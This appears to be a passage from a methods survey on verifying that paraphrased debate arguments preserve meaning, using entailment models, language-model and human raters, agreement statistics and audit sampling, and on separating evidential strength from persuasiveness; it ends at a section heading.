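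R4 passes the entailment check in both directions, although its emphasis has changed. It would pass even in a debate about the inspectors' negligence, because neither text includes the question the judges have to decide. Other changes in an argument's force can also pass.

### From reframed arguments to semantic entropy

Researchers used entailment to control the rewording of arguments well before current language models. In the ENTRUST system, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model to make arguments sound more trustworthy, but it sometimes changed the content, for example by turning "soft power" into "military strength". They therefore had it write several versions of each argument, scored each one with an NLI model, and kept the version with the highest entailment score. In this example, the selected version replaced "soft power" with "diplomatic communication".

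Human raters scored how well each version preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average over 150 arguments was 3.30 with the entailment step and 3.00 without it, while versions by human writers scored 3.63. Removing the step therefore cost 0.30 points, nearly half of the gap between the unchecked model and the human writers. (The trained model was the same in both conditions, so the selection step accounts for the difference.)

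Choosing the best of several versions is a weaker check than requiring a minimum score, because it always accepts one version, even if all of them are wrong. One published output changed the US "targeted killing" of an Iranian general to US "involvement in the execution" of the general, which makes the American role vaguer and suggests that a court sentenced him.

The test in both directions became popular through work on a different problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures how unsure a model is about the answer to a question. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.94 if these count as three answers and 0.33 if the first two count as one. Kuhn et al. call the second figure semantic entropy.

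To group the answers, they used the NLI model DeBERTa-large and required entailment to be the top label in both directions. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone makes no claim. For an argument, the equivalent would be including the question under debate. On 300 answers they labelled by hand, the check was right 92.7% of the time for trivia questions and 95.5% for questions about a passage.

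Paraphrase sets need more caution than semantic entropy, which can tolerate a few grouping errors among many answers. A single altered argument could produce the largest verdict shift in an experiment. To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compared each new answer with only one member of each group, reasoning that equivalence carries over from one pair to the next. An NLI model's judgments may not carry over in this way. It might classify "probably" and "very probably" as equivalent, then "very probably" and "almost certainly", then "almost certainly" and "certainly". It is safer to compare every version directly with the source.

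*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to a wider audience as a way to catch arbitrary false answers. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini instead of the NLI model to group longer answers about subjects such as vaccination and government surveillance. It isn't clear that a language model groups answers better than an NLI model does. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups each produced with a human annotator's, and neither was consistently closer.

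A recent variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), groups answers by the distance between their embeddings instead of by entailment. This would be a poor choice for arguments, since Frias found that an instruction's embedding is often closer to that of its reversal than to that of a faithful restatement. It may still work for short factual answers.

### Choosing a cut-off

Current paraphrase checks usually set a cut-off for the entailment score instead of relying on the top label. *VWEN* (2026), which describes a small model for paraphrasing Vietnamese, requires a score of at least 0.80 in both directions. NLI models differ in how extreme their scores tend to be, so this cut-off may be strict for one model and lenient for another, and a pair that passes it doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being equivalent.

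A higher cut-off removes more altered versions but also more faithful ones, and the loss of faithful versions can be large. In the *VWEN* pipeline, the NLI model was wrong about roughly half of the pairs it marked as drifting in both directions, and a language model had to confirm each pair before the team used it as an example of changed meaning. An experimenter can choose a cut-off by having people label perhaps a hundred versions as faithful or altered, plotting how many of each pass at different values, and fixing the value before generating the rest.

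### Language models as raters

Language-model raters can follow instructions that an NLI model can't, such as which differences to ignore. The most thorough recent pipeline combines the two. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured the "accessibility" of test questions, meaning the share of a question's equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. Their pipeline works as follows:

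1. GPT-4.1-mini writes candidate wordings, with a hint about structure (such as reordering the clauses) or tone.
2. A word-overlap filter, the same as in the group's earlier study, removes near-copies.
3. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each compare the candidate with the original and answer "yes" or "no". Both must answer "yes".
4. An NLI model, bart-large-mnli, must give an entailment score above 0.75 in both directions.
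5. Questions with fewer than five valid wordings leave the study.

Unlike the earlier study, this one separates writing from checking, although all three language models come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors. Under their prompt, the raters judge whether the two questions could replace each other, carry the same assumptions and have the same answer. An argument has no answer to compare, so a prompt for arguments would need the list of fixed points instead.

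Five annotators then judged 1,072 pairs that the pipeline had accepted, with one judgement per pair. They agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the set of questions, and thought that about 2.6% of the accepted wordings had changed the question. These figures don't show how many altered candidates the checks caught or how many good ones they rejected.

A checker can also agree with human judges on most items while missing most of the faulty ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as checkers of BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. Human judges found about 5.5% of the pairs faulty, so a checker that approved everything would be right 94.5% of the time. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often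 than a panel of five people did. Yet they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

This is another reason to plant unfaithful paraphrases among the candidates and report what share of them the check catches. The planted errors should resemble those that models make, because a check may catch every reversed claim and still miss dropped hedges.

Error rates also depend on the text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) compared two raters, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on paraphrases of several kinds of text. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% to 87% of paraphrases when the texts were unrelated to the animal preference under study, but only 39% to 59% when the texts contradicted it. Much of this drop seems to come from wrongly rejecting faithful paraphrases. If GPT-5-mini's verdicts are taken as correct, GPT-4o-mini's false-negative rate rose from about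 9% on the unrelated texts to between 36% and 52% on the contradicting ones. A rater that works well on arguments about an uncontroversial topic may therefore reject many faithful paraphrases of an argument about abortion.

### A check with two vetoes

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) uses a simpler procedure that would suit arguments fairly well. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, consists of 285 short dilemmas in which a person or animal faces little danger and an object faces more. In one, a dog stands in shallow water beside an e-book reader that has just fallen in. The researchers wanted to know whether models' choices depended on the wording of the dilemmas.

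Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep the setting, the numbers, the exposure time and the order of the two options, and to add no hazards or moral rules. Two models from other companies, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning, kept the task constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers removed any rewrite that failed one of these checks with either rater, which left 262 prompts. They inspected 50 of these and found no change of meaning, though 50 is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

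The fourth question is worth reusing because it prevents near-copies from counting as successes. Separate answers also show why a version failed, which a single verdict on equivalence would not.

None of the four models that answered the rewritten prompts showed a statistically reliable change in its choices, but some estimates were very imprecise. One model favoured the person or animal 5.6 percentage points less often after rewording, with a 95% confidence interval from −22.3 to +9.8, so a large effect of wording remains possible.

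### What discarding failures does to the sample

Li and colleagues did not try to repair the 23 rejected rewrites, so they left the corresponding prompts out of the comparison. In their published figures, GLM 5.3 Flash favoured the person or animal at least once in four attempts on 41.8% of all 285 original prompts and on 40.1% of the 262 that remained. For the other three models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point.

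The sample hardly changed, mainly because the raters rejected so few prompts. By subtraction, GLM favoured the person or animal at least once on 14 of the 23 rejected prompts (61%). With so few prompts, the difference from the accepted prompts could be chance, but a difference of that size would have mattered if the raters had rejected half of the prompts instead of 8%. GLM was also one of the two raters, which a stricter design would avoid.

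Heavier losses are common. The accessibility study ended up with 106 of the 500 questions in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, although its scoring requirements may also have removed some questions. The arguments most likely to be lost are those with many hedges, exact quantities or closely linked steps, because they give a rewriting model the most chances to make mistakes. They may also be the arguments on which phrasing affects judges most. An experiment that loses them could find stable verdicts only because it tested the easy cases.

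Failed paraphrases can also be repaired instead of discarded. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers rewrote every paraphrase that had failed on meaning or naturalness and marked it as corrected, so the study lost no items. Repair takes more work, but it would keep difficult arguments in the set, and an experimenter could use the marks to compare verdicts on corrected and uncorrected versions.

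Another approach is to ask the model for new paraphrases until one passes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* describes doing this when a reworded mathematics problem had the wrong numbers. This works well with an exact check like that one, but it is risky with a check that can make mistakes, because each new attempt at a difficult argument is another chance for the check to accept a changed meaning.

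### Where the checks struggle with arguments

NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, while a debate speech may run to several hundred words. One missing "probably" is a much smaller part of a long speech than of the bridge argument, so the model may still give the speech's paraphrase a high score. Comparing the texts sentence by sentence doesn't fully solve this, since a good paraphrase may split a sentence or move its content elsewhere.

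Language-model raters can process longer texts. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) comes closest to testing a rater on multi-step arguments. It used GPT-5.1 to compare models' written reasoning with paraphrases of it. GPT-5.1 rated the steps logically equivalent in 98 of 100 cases in science, 93 in mathematics and 92 in logic. These are approval rates, and the rater could have approved some paraphrases that altered the reasoning.

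An entailment check can miss a changed link between claims in a text of any length. If a paraphrase replaces "so" with "and", an NLI model trained on the judgements of readers who infer the missing link may well report entailment in both directions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the related point that splitting or formalising a text can preserve its truth without preserving what it implies.

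The links can also change while every separate claim remains. Here is a fifth version of the bridge argument:

- R5: "The storm alone does not explain the collapse, so the bridge probably failed because two bolts were missing. Inspectors found both holes empty the day before."

R5 has the same facts, hedge and attribution as the source. But in the source, the empty holes are the reason for doubting that the storm was the whole cause. R5 uses that doubt as a reason to blame the bolts and leaves the doubt itself unsupported. An opponent could therefore ask why the storm couldn't have been the whole cause, when in the source the empty holes are already given as the reason.

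*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents MontageLie, a benchmark built from altered texts of this kind. It contains misleading summaries of television episodes and books in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is wrong.

### Checking claim by claim

A partial remedy is to break the argument into short claims and check each one. *CLATTER* (2025) gives instructions for doing this with a language model, which splits a text into statements that can each be true or false, then marks each one as supported by another text, contradicted by it, or neutral. For an argument, the links and hedges also need to be listed as separate claims.

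The five numbered points in the rewriting prompt for the bridge argument already form such a list. The check has to run in both directions here too. These are again expected outcomes:

| Check | R3 | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the version support each claim in the source? | Yes, all five | The link from the finding to the storm is neutral |
| Does the source support each claim in the version? | "Two missing bolts caused the failure" is neutral | "The point about the storm is a reason to blame the bolts" is neutral |

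This shows which claim changed, so a person can confirm the error in seconds or correct the sentence. Length also matters less because each question concerns one claim.

Splitting a text into claims also introduces errors. The worked example in the *CLATTER* prompt divides "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, one of which is "the doors are paint". Methods also differ in how finely they divide a text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from about 20 to about 33 across methods.

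The more claims a rater checks, the more likely it is to reject a faithful version by mistake. If it wrongly rejects 1% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 5% of faithful versions with a list of five claims, 18% with 20, and 28% with 33. *SoK* reports that the evidence on whether splitting claims improves fact-checking is mixed, for roughly this reason. For arguments, the best compromise seems to be a short list of claims that a person has corrected, used alongside a check of the whole text.

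### How many altered versions get through

Suppose a rewriting model produces 1,000 candidate paraphrases, of which 150 alter the argument and 850 are sound. A check that rejects 80% of the altered versions and accepts 90% of the sound ones would accept 30 altered versions and 765 sound ones, so 3.8% of the accepted versions would be altered. It would also reject 120 altered versions and 85 sound ones, so 41% of the rejected versions would be sound.

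If the 3.8% of accepted versions that alter the argument are scattered at random, about 32% of sets with ten accepted versions will contain at least one. These altered versions will barely affect the average verdict shift. But an experimenter who reports the largest shift in each set, which is closer to what the Lipschitz condition requires, may often be reporting the effect of an altered argument.

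A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would catch 24 of the remaining 30 altered versions and pass about 689 of the 765 sound ones, so 0.9% of the versions that pass both checks would be altered.

However, language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kohli then compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of the pairs, which partly explains the low accuracy,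 but Kohli found that the difficulty of the pairs explained little of the overlap in errors.

If two checks each make an error with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is φ, the probability that both make it is

$$p^2+\varphi\,p(1-p).$$

For altered versions, *p* is 0.2. With φ = 0.39, about 10% of them pass both checks instead of 4%, so the second check catches only about half of those the first misses.

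| Checks | Altered versions accepted | Sound versions accepted | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 850 | 15% |
| One | 30 | 765 | 3.8% |
| Two, independent errors | 6 | 689 | 0.9% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 15 | 718 | 2.1% |
| Two, correlation 0.53 | 19 | 729 | 2.5% |

The last row uses a figure from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that label shopping products. It found a correlation of 0.53 between raters from the same model family and 0.34 between raters from different families, so it makes sense to choose raters from different companies. Adding many more raters brings little benefit, since the study estimates that its 21 raters provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Neither study measured errors on reworded arguments, so the correlations are only a rough guide.

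Some evidence suggests that adding a second rater can improve on this. In their earlier study, Faghih and colleagues found that people agreed with 92.4% of accepted rewordings of school mathematics problems when GPT-4.1-mini was the only language-model rater, and with about 97.7% when a second model also had to approve. Adding GPT-5 shrank the average set by 13%. If GPT-5 was that second model, it removed about three quarters of the rewordings that changed the meaning and 8% of the sound ones. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the rewordings, so the errors it missed may have been unusually easy for another model to find.

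The share of altered versions among accepted paraphrases also depends on the share before the check, which probably rises with the size of the edit. Suppose 5% of small edits and 40% of large edits alter the argument. The single check above would leave 1.2% altered among the accepted small edits and 12.9% among the accepted large ones. Verdicts would then shift more in the large-edit bin even if wording had no effect on the judges. A single error rate for the whole paraphrase set would hide this difference, so the experimenter needs a separate estimate for each bin. An automatic check can't provide these estimates because they have to measure the check's own mistakes.

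## Checking equivalence with human raters

People can provide those estimates by rereading a sample of the versions that passed the automatic checks. They may also find errors that models miss, although the one person in the BLiMP comparison overlooked more than half of the faulty pairs. How much raters notice in an argument probably depends a lot on the question they are asked.

### Four questions for raters

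Raters are usually asked whether two texts mean the same thing. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, had raters answer this question for 5,801 pairs of sentences from news stories. The raters accepted 67% of the pairs, although in most of these one sentence contained something the other lacked. In one accepted pair, only one sentence calls a company's new boss the "longtime confidant" of the old one. Raters with this standard would almost certainly accept R4 and probably R3 too, since R3 tells the same story about the same bridge.

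A graded scale, such as 1 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning), lets raters record small doubts. But R3 lost one word and R4 gained two, so a rater might give both a 4, and the experimenter couldn't tell that only one of them changes the argument. A high score doesn't guarantee equivalence either. In *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024), two people judged whether each of 338 sentence pairs was a paraphrase. Earlier raters had scored all the pairs between 4 and 5 for similarity, where 5 meant complete equivalence, but the two people accepted only 109 (32%) and rejected some that had scored 5. People also use such scales differently. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected graded ratings for several language tasks and found the lowest agreement for paraphrasing, between 0.70 and 0.77 compared with 0.84 overall, on an index where 1 means that the ratings don't vary.

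Raters can instead list every difference they find. This makes them compare the texts phrase by phrase, so most would notice that R3 lacks "probably" and that R4 adds "had already". Cohn, Callison-Burch and Lapata, in *Constructing Corpora for the Development and Evaluation of Paraphrase Systems*, went further and defined paraphrase by matching the words of one text to those of the other, which produced high agreement. But a list doesn't show which differences matter. R2 would get a much longer list than R3, even though R2 is the better paraphrase.

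The last option is to ask raters whether someone could accept one text and reject the other. For R3 the answer is yes, because a person who thinks the bolts were the most likely cause, but gives the storm some chance, would accept the source and reject R3. For R4 the answer is no, as long as the debate is about the cause. This question comes closest to what an experimenter needs to know, but raters have to imagine such a person, and an imaginative rater can find a reason to reject almost any paraphrase. Wu's annotators had a similar rule for doubtful cases but applied it very differently from one another.

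The table shows the answers I would expect from a typical rater, which nobody has measured.

| Question | R3 ("probably" dropped) | R4 ("had already" added) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning? | Usually yes | Yes |
| Fidelity from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| List any difference | "Probably" is missing | "Had already" is new |
| Could someone accept one and reject the other? | Yes | No, in a debate about the cause |

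It makes sense to combine the last two questions, so that raters find the differences before deciding whether they matter:

> Texts A and B come from a debate about why a bridge collapsed. (1) List every difference in what they claim, how sure they sound, whom they credit, and how they connect reasons to conclusions. If you find none, write "none". (2) For each difference, could a reasonable person accept one text and reject the other because of it? If so, describe that person's view in one sentence.

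There is some evidence against asking raters for this much detail. When Dolan and Brockett added a checkbox for pairs in which one sentence fully entailed the other, their raters became frustrated, worked more slowly and agreed less. But in nearly all of their pairs, one sentence contained information the other lacked, so a strict question was hard to answer. Candidate versions of an argument will probably differ in fewer ways, and a small pilot would show whether raters can answer detailed questions about them.

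### Rating fluency, fidelity and persuasion separately

Falk, Eichel and Piccirilli (2023), in *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, used a questionnaire better suited to an experiment on arguments. They were competing to build software that detects persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and slogans, in news articles. To get more training text, they made rough paraphrases of paragraphs by machine-translating them into another language and back.

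One volunteer per language rated the paraphrases in English, French, Italian, Russian and German, though one of the researchers finished the German ratings. Each volunteer's sample had ten original paragraphs, each with one paraphrase for every available intermediate language, so the English rater read 50 paraphrases. Raters scored each paraphrase from 1 to 5 for fluency, fidelity to the original and surface variability, meaning how much the wording had changed. They also judged whether it kept the original's persuasion technique.

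Fluency averaged about 4. Fidelity averaged between 3 and 4, so the paraphrases lost some information, and surface variability never averaged more than 3.5. Separate scores are useful because a near-copy should get high fidelity but low variability, which an overall quality score would hide.

The raters' answers about persuasion varied by language and technique. Loaded language mostly survived in the German paraphrases but not in the English or French ones, and whether slogans survived depended more on the intermediate language. A separate part of the study makes these answers hard to trust. In it, the same raters judged whether translated paragraphs contained a technique, and Falk and colleagues mixed in six untouched originals per language as controls. The German rater found no loaded language in over 70% of the originals that were supposed to contain it. The English rater found no slogans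 in any of the originals labelled as containing them, and the French and German raters missed them in half.

A rater's judgment that a technique disappeared is weak evidence unless the experimenter knows how often raters say the same about unchanged text. With one rater per language, the experimenter also can't tell whether a second rater would have agreed.

### How much raters agree

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, is easy to misread. Two people who answer "same" to everything without reading will agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

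$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For yes-or-no answers, *D<sub>o</sub>* is how often two ratings of the same item differ, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is how often two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa applies the same idea to two raters but calculates chance agreement slightly differently.

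Suppose two raters each check 100 versions and disagree on four of them.

| Set | Both "same" | Both "different" | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all versions sound | 96 | 0 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |
| Half the versions altered | 48 | 48 | 4 | 96% | 0.92 |

In the first set, 196 of the 200 ratings are "same" and 4 are "different". Two ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 196 × 4 / (200 × 199), or 3.9%, which is close to the observed disagreement rate of 4%. Alpha is therefore about zero even though 98% of the ratings are "same". It is low because the raters never agreed that any version was altered. That may mean they can't recognise altered versions, or only that the set contained none, and alpha can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding versions that the experimenter has deliberately altered can distinguish between them, because raters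 who recognise alterations should agree that these versions are "different".

Real studies show the same pattern. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, asked people whether a news interviewer had paraphrased any part of a guest's statement. In a set where the majority saw a paraphrase in 54 of 100 pairs, raters matched the majority view of the others 71% of the time and alpha was 0.32. In a random set with only 13 paraphrases, the match rate was 72% but alpha fell to 0.23. The gap between raw agreement and alpha can also be small. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists a study of negative campaigning with 98.7% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.87.

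Many current paraphrase studies report only raw agreement rates. Faghih and colleagues, for example, report only that their annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of rewordings, depending on the benchmark. But every pair had already passed those checks, so an annotator who always answered "yes" would have agreed with them on every pair.

Agreement in established datasets is decent but far from perfect:

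| Study | Raters per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dolan and Brockett, news sentences | 2, plus a third for disputes | 84%, kappa 0.62 |
| Michail and colleagues, very similar sentences | 2 | 83%, kappa 0.63 |
| Wegmann and colleagues, interviews | 3 to 21 | 65% to 72%, alpha 0.19 to 0.32 |

Wegmann and colleagues think that most disagreements among their raters come from pairs that people can reasonably read in two ways. In one pair, a guest said that maybe the money would help, and the host replied, "It can't hurt." Nine of 20 raters called this a paraphrase. Raters who saw a paraphrase tended to highlight similar words, so they agreed more about where it was than about whether there was one. This is another reason to have raters point to a difference instead of giving only an overall verdict.

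### How often raters accept altered texts

Raters can also agree with each other and still be too lenient. In *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, Liu and Soh (2022) re-examined the 3,900 news pairs that Dolan and Brockett's raters had accepted, and found at least one inconsistent name, number or similar detail in 3,016 of them (77%). In one pair, a stock rises $2.11 in one sentence and $1.63 in the other.

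This figure overstates how much the raters missed. Dolan and Brockett replaced many names, dates and amounts with generic tags before showing the sentences to raters, then restored the originals for publication. If they did that here, the raters would have seen the same tag for money in both sentences. Some inconsistent details are also harmless, such as a job title that appears in only one sentence. The figure is better evidence about the dataset than about how carefully people read, and it's a good reason to show raters the exact texts that judges will read.

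The results also depend on how equivalence is defined for the raters. In *Improving Large-scale Paraphrase Acquisition and Generation*, Dou, Jiang and Xu (2022) first told crowdworkers to accept pairs of sentences from Twitter even if one contained new, relevant information. Six people judged each pair, with an average kappa of 0.70. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, used it to find new pairs, and had two experienced annotators judge those pairs by a stricter definition, which ruled out extra facts needing verification. The annotators accepted only 53% of the pairs. Some of the rejected pairs were probably the classifier's mistakes, but a looser definition clearly lets through many texts unsuitable for an experiment on arguments.

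### A rating protocol

The raters shouldn't also serve as judges, because anyone who has compared R3 with the source knows that the word "probably" is in question. Raters should see the texts in random order, labelled A and B, without knowing which is the source. Otherwise they may treat the source as correct and look only for what the other text leaves out. They need to know what the debate is about, since that determines whether R4 is acceptable.

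Short practical training for raters seems worthwhile. Wegmann and colleagues gave people a 15-minute course in which they had to classify examples correctly before moving on, then tested them with comprehension and attention checks. Only 49% of those who finished the course passed the checks.

Experimenters can check whether raters stay careful by planting pairs whose correct answer they already know. Dou and colleagues hid one planted pair in every five. Raters who got it wrong saw an explanation, and only those who stayed above 85% accuracy could continue. Wahle also included non-paraphrases among the test questions for annotators, and no annotator made more than one mistake about whether the meaning was preserved.

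For arguments, the altered plants should include small edits such as R3 and larger ones such as R5, which rearranges the reasoning. The faithful plants should also include both small and large edits, because Falk's controls show that raters can report a loss where nothing has changed. Explanations after mistakes help raters learn, so the experimenter should measure their accuracy on separate plants without feedback.

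Technical arguments need raters who know the field. A layperson might accept "a substantial effect" as a rewording of "a statistically significant effect", but the original phrase means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, and the effect could be tiny. Lay judges of the debate may not know this either, but an opponent might. For *PARADE* (2020), a computer science dataset, annotators with expertise in the subject rated each pair on a four-level scale of equivalence. Their average kappa against the majority verdict was 0.65. Two annotators did badly on this measure, so the five best annotators relabeled those two annotators' items without seeing the old labels.

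The experimenter also needs to decide how to handle disagreements before the ratings come in. Dolan and Brockett let a third rater decide. Michail's two raters discussed the 56 pairs they disagreed on. They counted the 13 they couldn't settle as non-paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than to prove that they are equivalent. Wegmann and colleagues collected more ratings for disputed pairs, up to 15 each.

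The number of objections needed to reject a version makes a large difference. Suppose each of three raters independently catches 70% of altered versions and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. Rejecting a version when at least two raters object catches 78% of altered versions and loses 0.7% of sound ones. Rejecting it after a single objection catches 97% but loses 14%. A reasonable compromise is to discuss any version that gets an objection and reject it if the doubt remains. This keeps more sound versions than rejecting after a single objection, and two raters who missed a lost hedge can't simply outvote one who noticed it.

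### How many versions to check

A small experiment needs no sampling. With ten arguments and twelve versions of each, raters can read all 120. In larger sets they can audit a random sample, but an audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share *p* of the versions is altered, the chance that *n* random versions are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

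$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If raters find no changes in meaning in a sample of 50 versions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 versions with no errors, or 473 if the raters find one.

These figures assume that raters catch every altered version. If planted pairs suggest that they catch 80%, a clean audit has to cover 373 versions to support the 1% bound. At the 47% rate that one person achieved on BLiMP, the audit would have to cover 636. Twenty planted pairs give only a rough estimate of the detection rate.

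The sample should include a higher proportion of large edits than the full set does. In the earlier example, 1.2% of the small edits accepted by the automatic check were altered versions, compared with 12.9% of the large ones. Suppose a set has 900 small edits and 100 large ones. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about ten large edits, with a 25% chance that none of them were altered versions. With 50 large edits in the sample, that chance is about 0.1%. An experimenter also expects the largest verdict shifts from large edits, so undetected changes in meaning among them are especially likely to distort the result.

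The overall error rate then has to weight small and large edits by their shares of the whole set. If raters find a changed meaning in one of 50 small edits and six of 50 large ones, the error rates are 2% and 12%. If small edits make up 90% of the set, the estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%, not the 7% found in the sample.

### Differences that nobody can name

This checking may seem excessive, since the differences that raters miss may be harmless. Raters are trained and compare the two texts side by side, while judges read only one of them, so judges will surely miss any difference that raters miss.

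Judges can respond to a difference without noticing it. If the raters overlook the missing "probably" in R3, the judges who read R3 may still be more confident than those who read the source, even though no judge has seen both texts. Such effects can be large, as in the Asian disease problem, where specialists still disagree about how the two descriptions differ.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the objection, because it reports both kinds of data on the same texts. Annotators rated how far reworded instructions for scoring a chatbot's answers required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, and the annotators largely agreed (alpha = 0.81). Ten other people then scored answers using the various wordings, and they agreed less (alpha = 0.63). Some of their disagreement would have occurred with identical instructions,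 so the study doesn't show how much the wording contributed, only that agreement about equivalence doesn't guarantee consistent responses.

The objection is still partly right, because a difference that careful raters can't find will often be too small to matter. But raters who compare versions can't establish that such a difference has no effect on readers. Testing that requires a separate group of people who each read one version and rate how convincing it is. A phrase can affect their ratings even if they don't know that another version lacks it.

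## How rewording changes the strength of an argument

People call an argument "strong" in two senses. Its persuasiveness is how much it sways its readers, and its evidential strength is how much its stated reasons support its conclusion. When separate readers rate how convincing a text is, they measure its persuasiveness. An experimenter who confuses the two senses can throw out the effect the experiment was meant to find.

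### Support and effect

Probability theory offers one way to express evidential strength. Let *H* be the claim that missing bolts caused the bridge to fail, and let *E* be the inspectors' finding that both holes were empty. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the finding favours *H*. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the bolts were the cause before hearing about the inspection. If the bolts were the cause, the holes must have been empty. If something else was the cause, the chance of finding two empty holes might still have been 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, and the reader should now think there is an 83% chance that the bolts were the cause.

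These numbers depend on the bridge and the inspection, so R1, R2 and R3 don't change them. But R3 changes the claim that the finding has to support. A probability of 83% is good support for saying that the bridge "probably failed" because of the bolts, but much weaker support for saying so without "probably". R3 therefore has lower evidential strength than the source, though it could still be more persuasive if readers trust its confident wording.

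A wording's persuasiveness is how far it actually moves readers. If the source moves them from 20% to 60% on average, and R2 moves a similar group from 20% to 68%, then R2 is eight points more persuasive, although it gives the same reasons. A more persuasive wording isn't necessarily manipulative, since R2's readers also end up closer to 83%, perhaps because the words "bolt holes" made the argument less confusing.

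In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) similarly distinguish convincing, which uses evidence to get people to reason, from persuading, which uses rhetoric and may be sound or unsound. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) also note that an argument with false premises can still succeed if people believe it, as fake news often does.

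The boundary between strength and persuasiveness is partly a convention. The work on information leakage suggests that a confident tone can be evidence about the speaker. But the definition above includes only the *stated* reasons, so anything readers infer from tone counts as persuasiveness. That seems right for a study of debate judges, since any shift in their verdicts matters in debate theory.

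### A filter that removes the effect

Using people's ratings of how convincing each version is to keep every paraphrase as strong as its source would filter out the differences that a debate experiment measures. The verdict shift is itself a difference in persuasiveness, so if the set includes only versions that move readers equally, the experiment can find only shifts close to zero.

To see how large the distortion could be, suppose the versions' true effects on verdicts, relative to the source, average zero and have a standard deviation of five percentage points. A pilot study measures these effects perfectly, and the experimenter keeps only the versions within two points of the source. That leaves 31% of the versions, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. The experimenter would conclude from the main experiment that wording hardly matters, having already removed every version that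 shifted verdicts by more than two points.

Real pilots have random error, which makes the filter less effective. If the error is as large as the effects, filtering reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to about 3.6. Filtering with a noisy pilot therefore hides less of the variation, but it still makes judges look more stable than they are, and it discards 78% of the versions.

Only evidential strength should therefore be a condition for entering the set. The experimenter should measure and report persuasiveness, but never use it to reject a version.

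This rule requires a way to check evidential strength that doesn't depend on readers' reactions, and the list of claims, hedges, attributions and links provides it. Raters may still think a smoothly written version is better supported, which is another reason to make them name a difference before they reject a version. A rater can object to R3 by pointing to "probably", but R2 stays in if a rater only feels that it is stronger, because that feeling reflects its persuasiveness.

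Some versions in the set will be more or less persuasive than the source, so a verdict may shift because the argument "got stronger". Here, "stronger" means only that the version persuades more people, which is the effect under study. The experimenter still needs to know how big these differences are and where they come from, and several studies of rewriting give some idea.

### Plain paraphrases that sounded less persuasive

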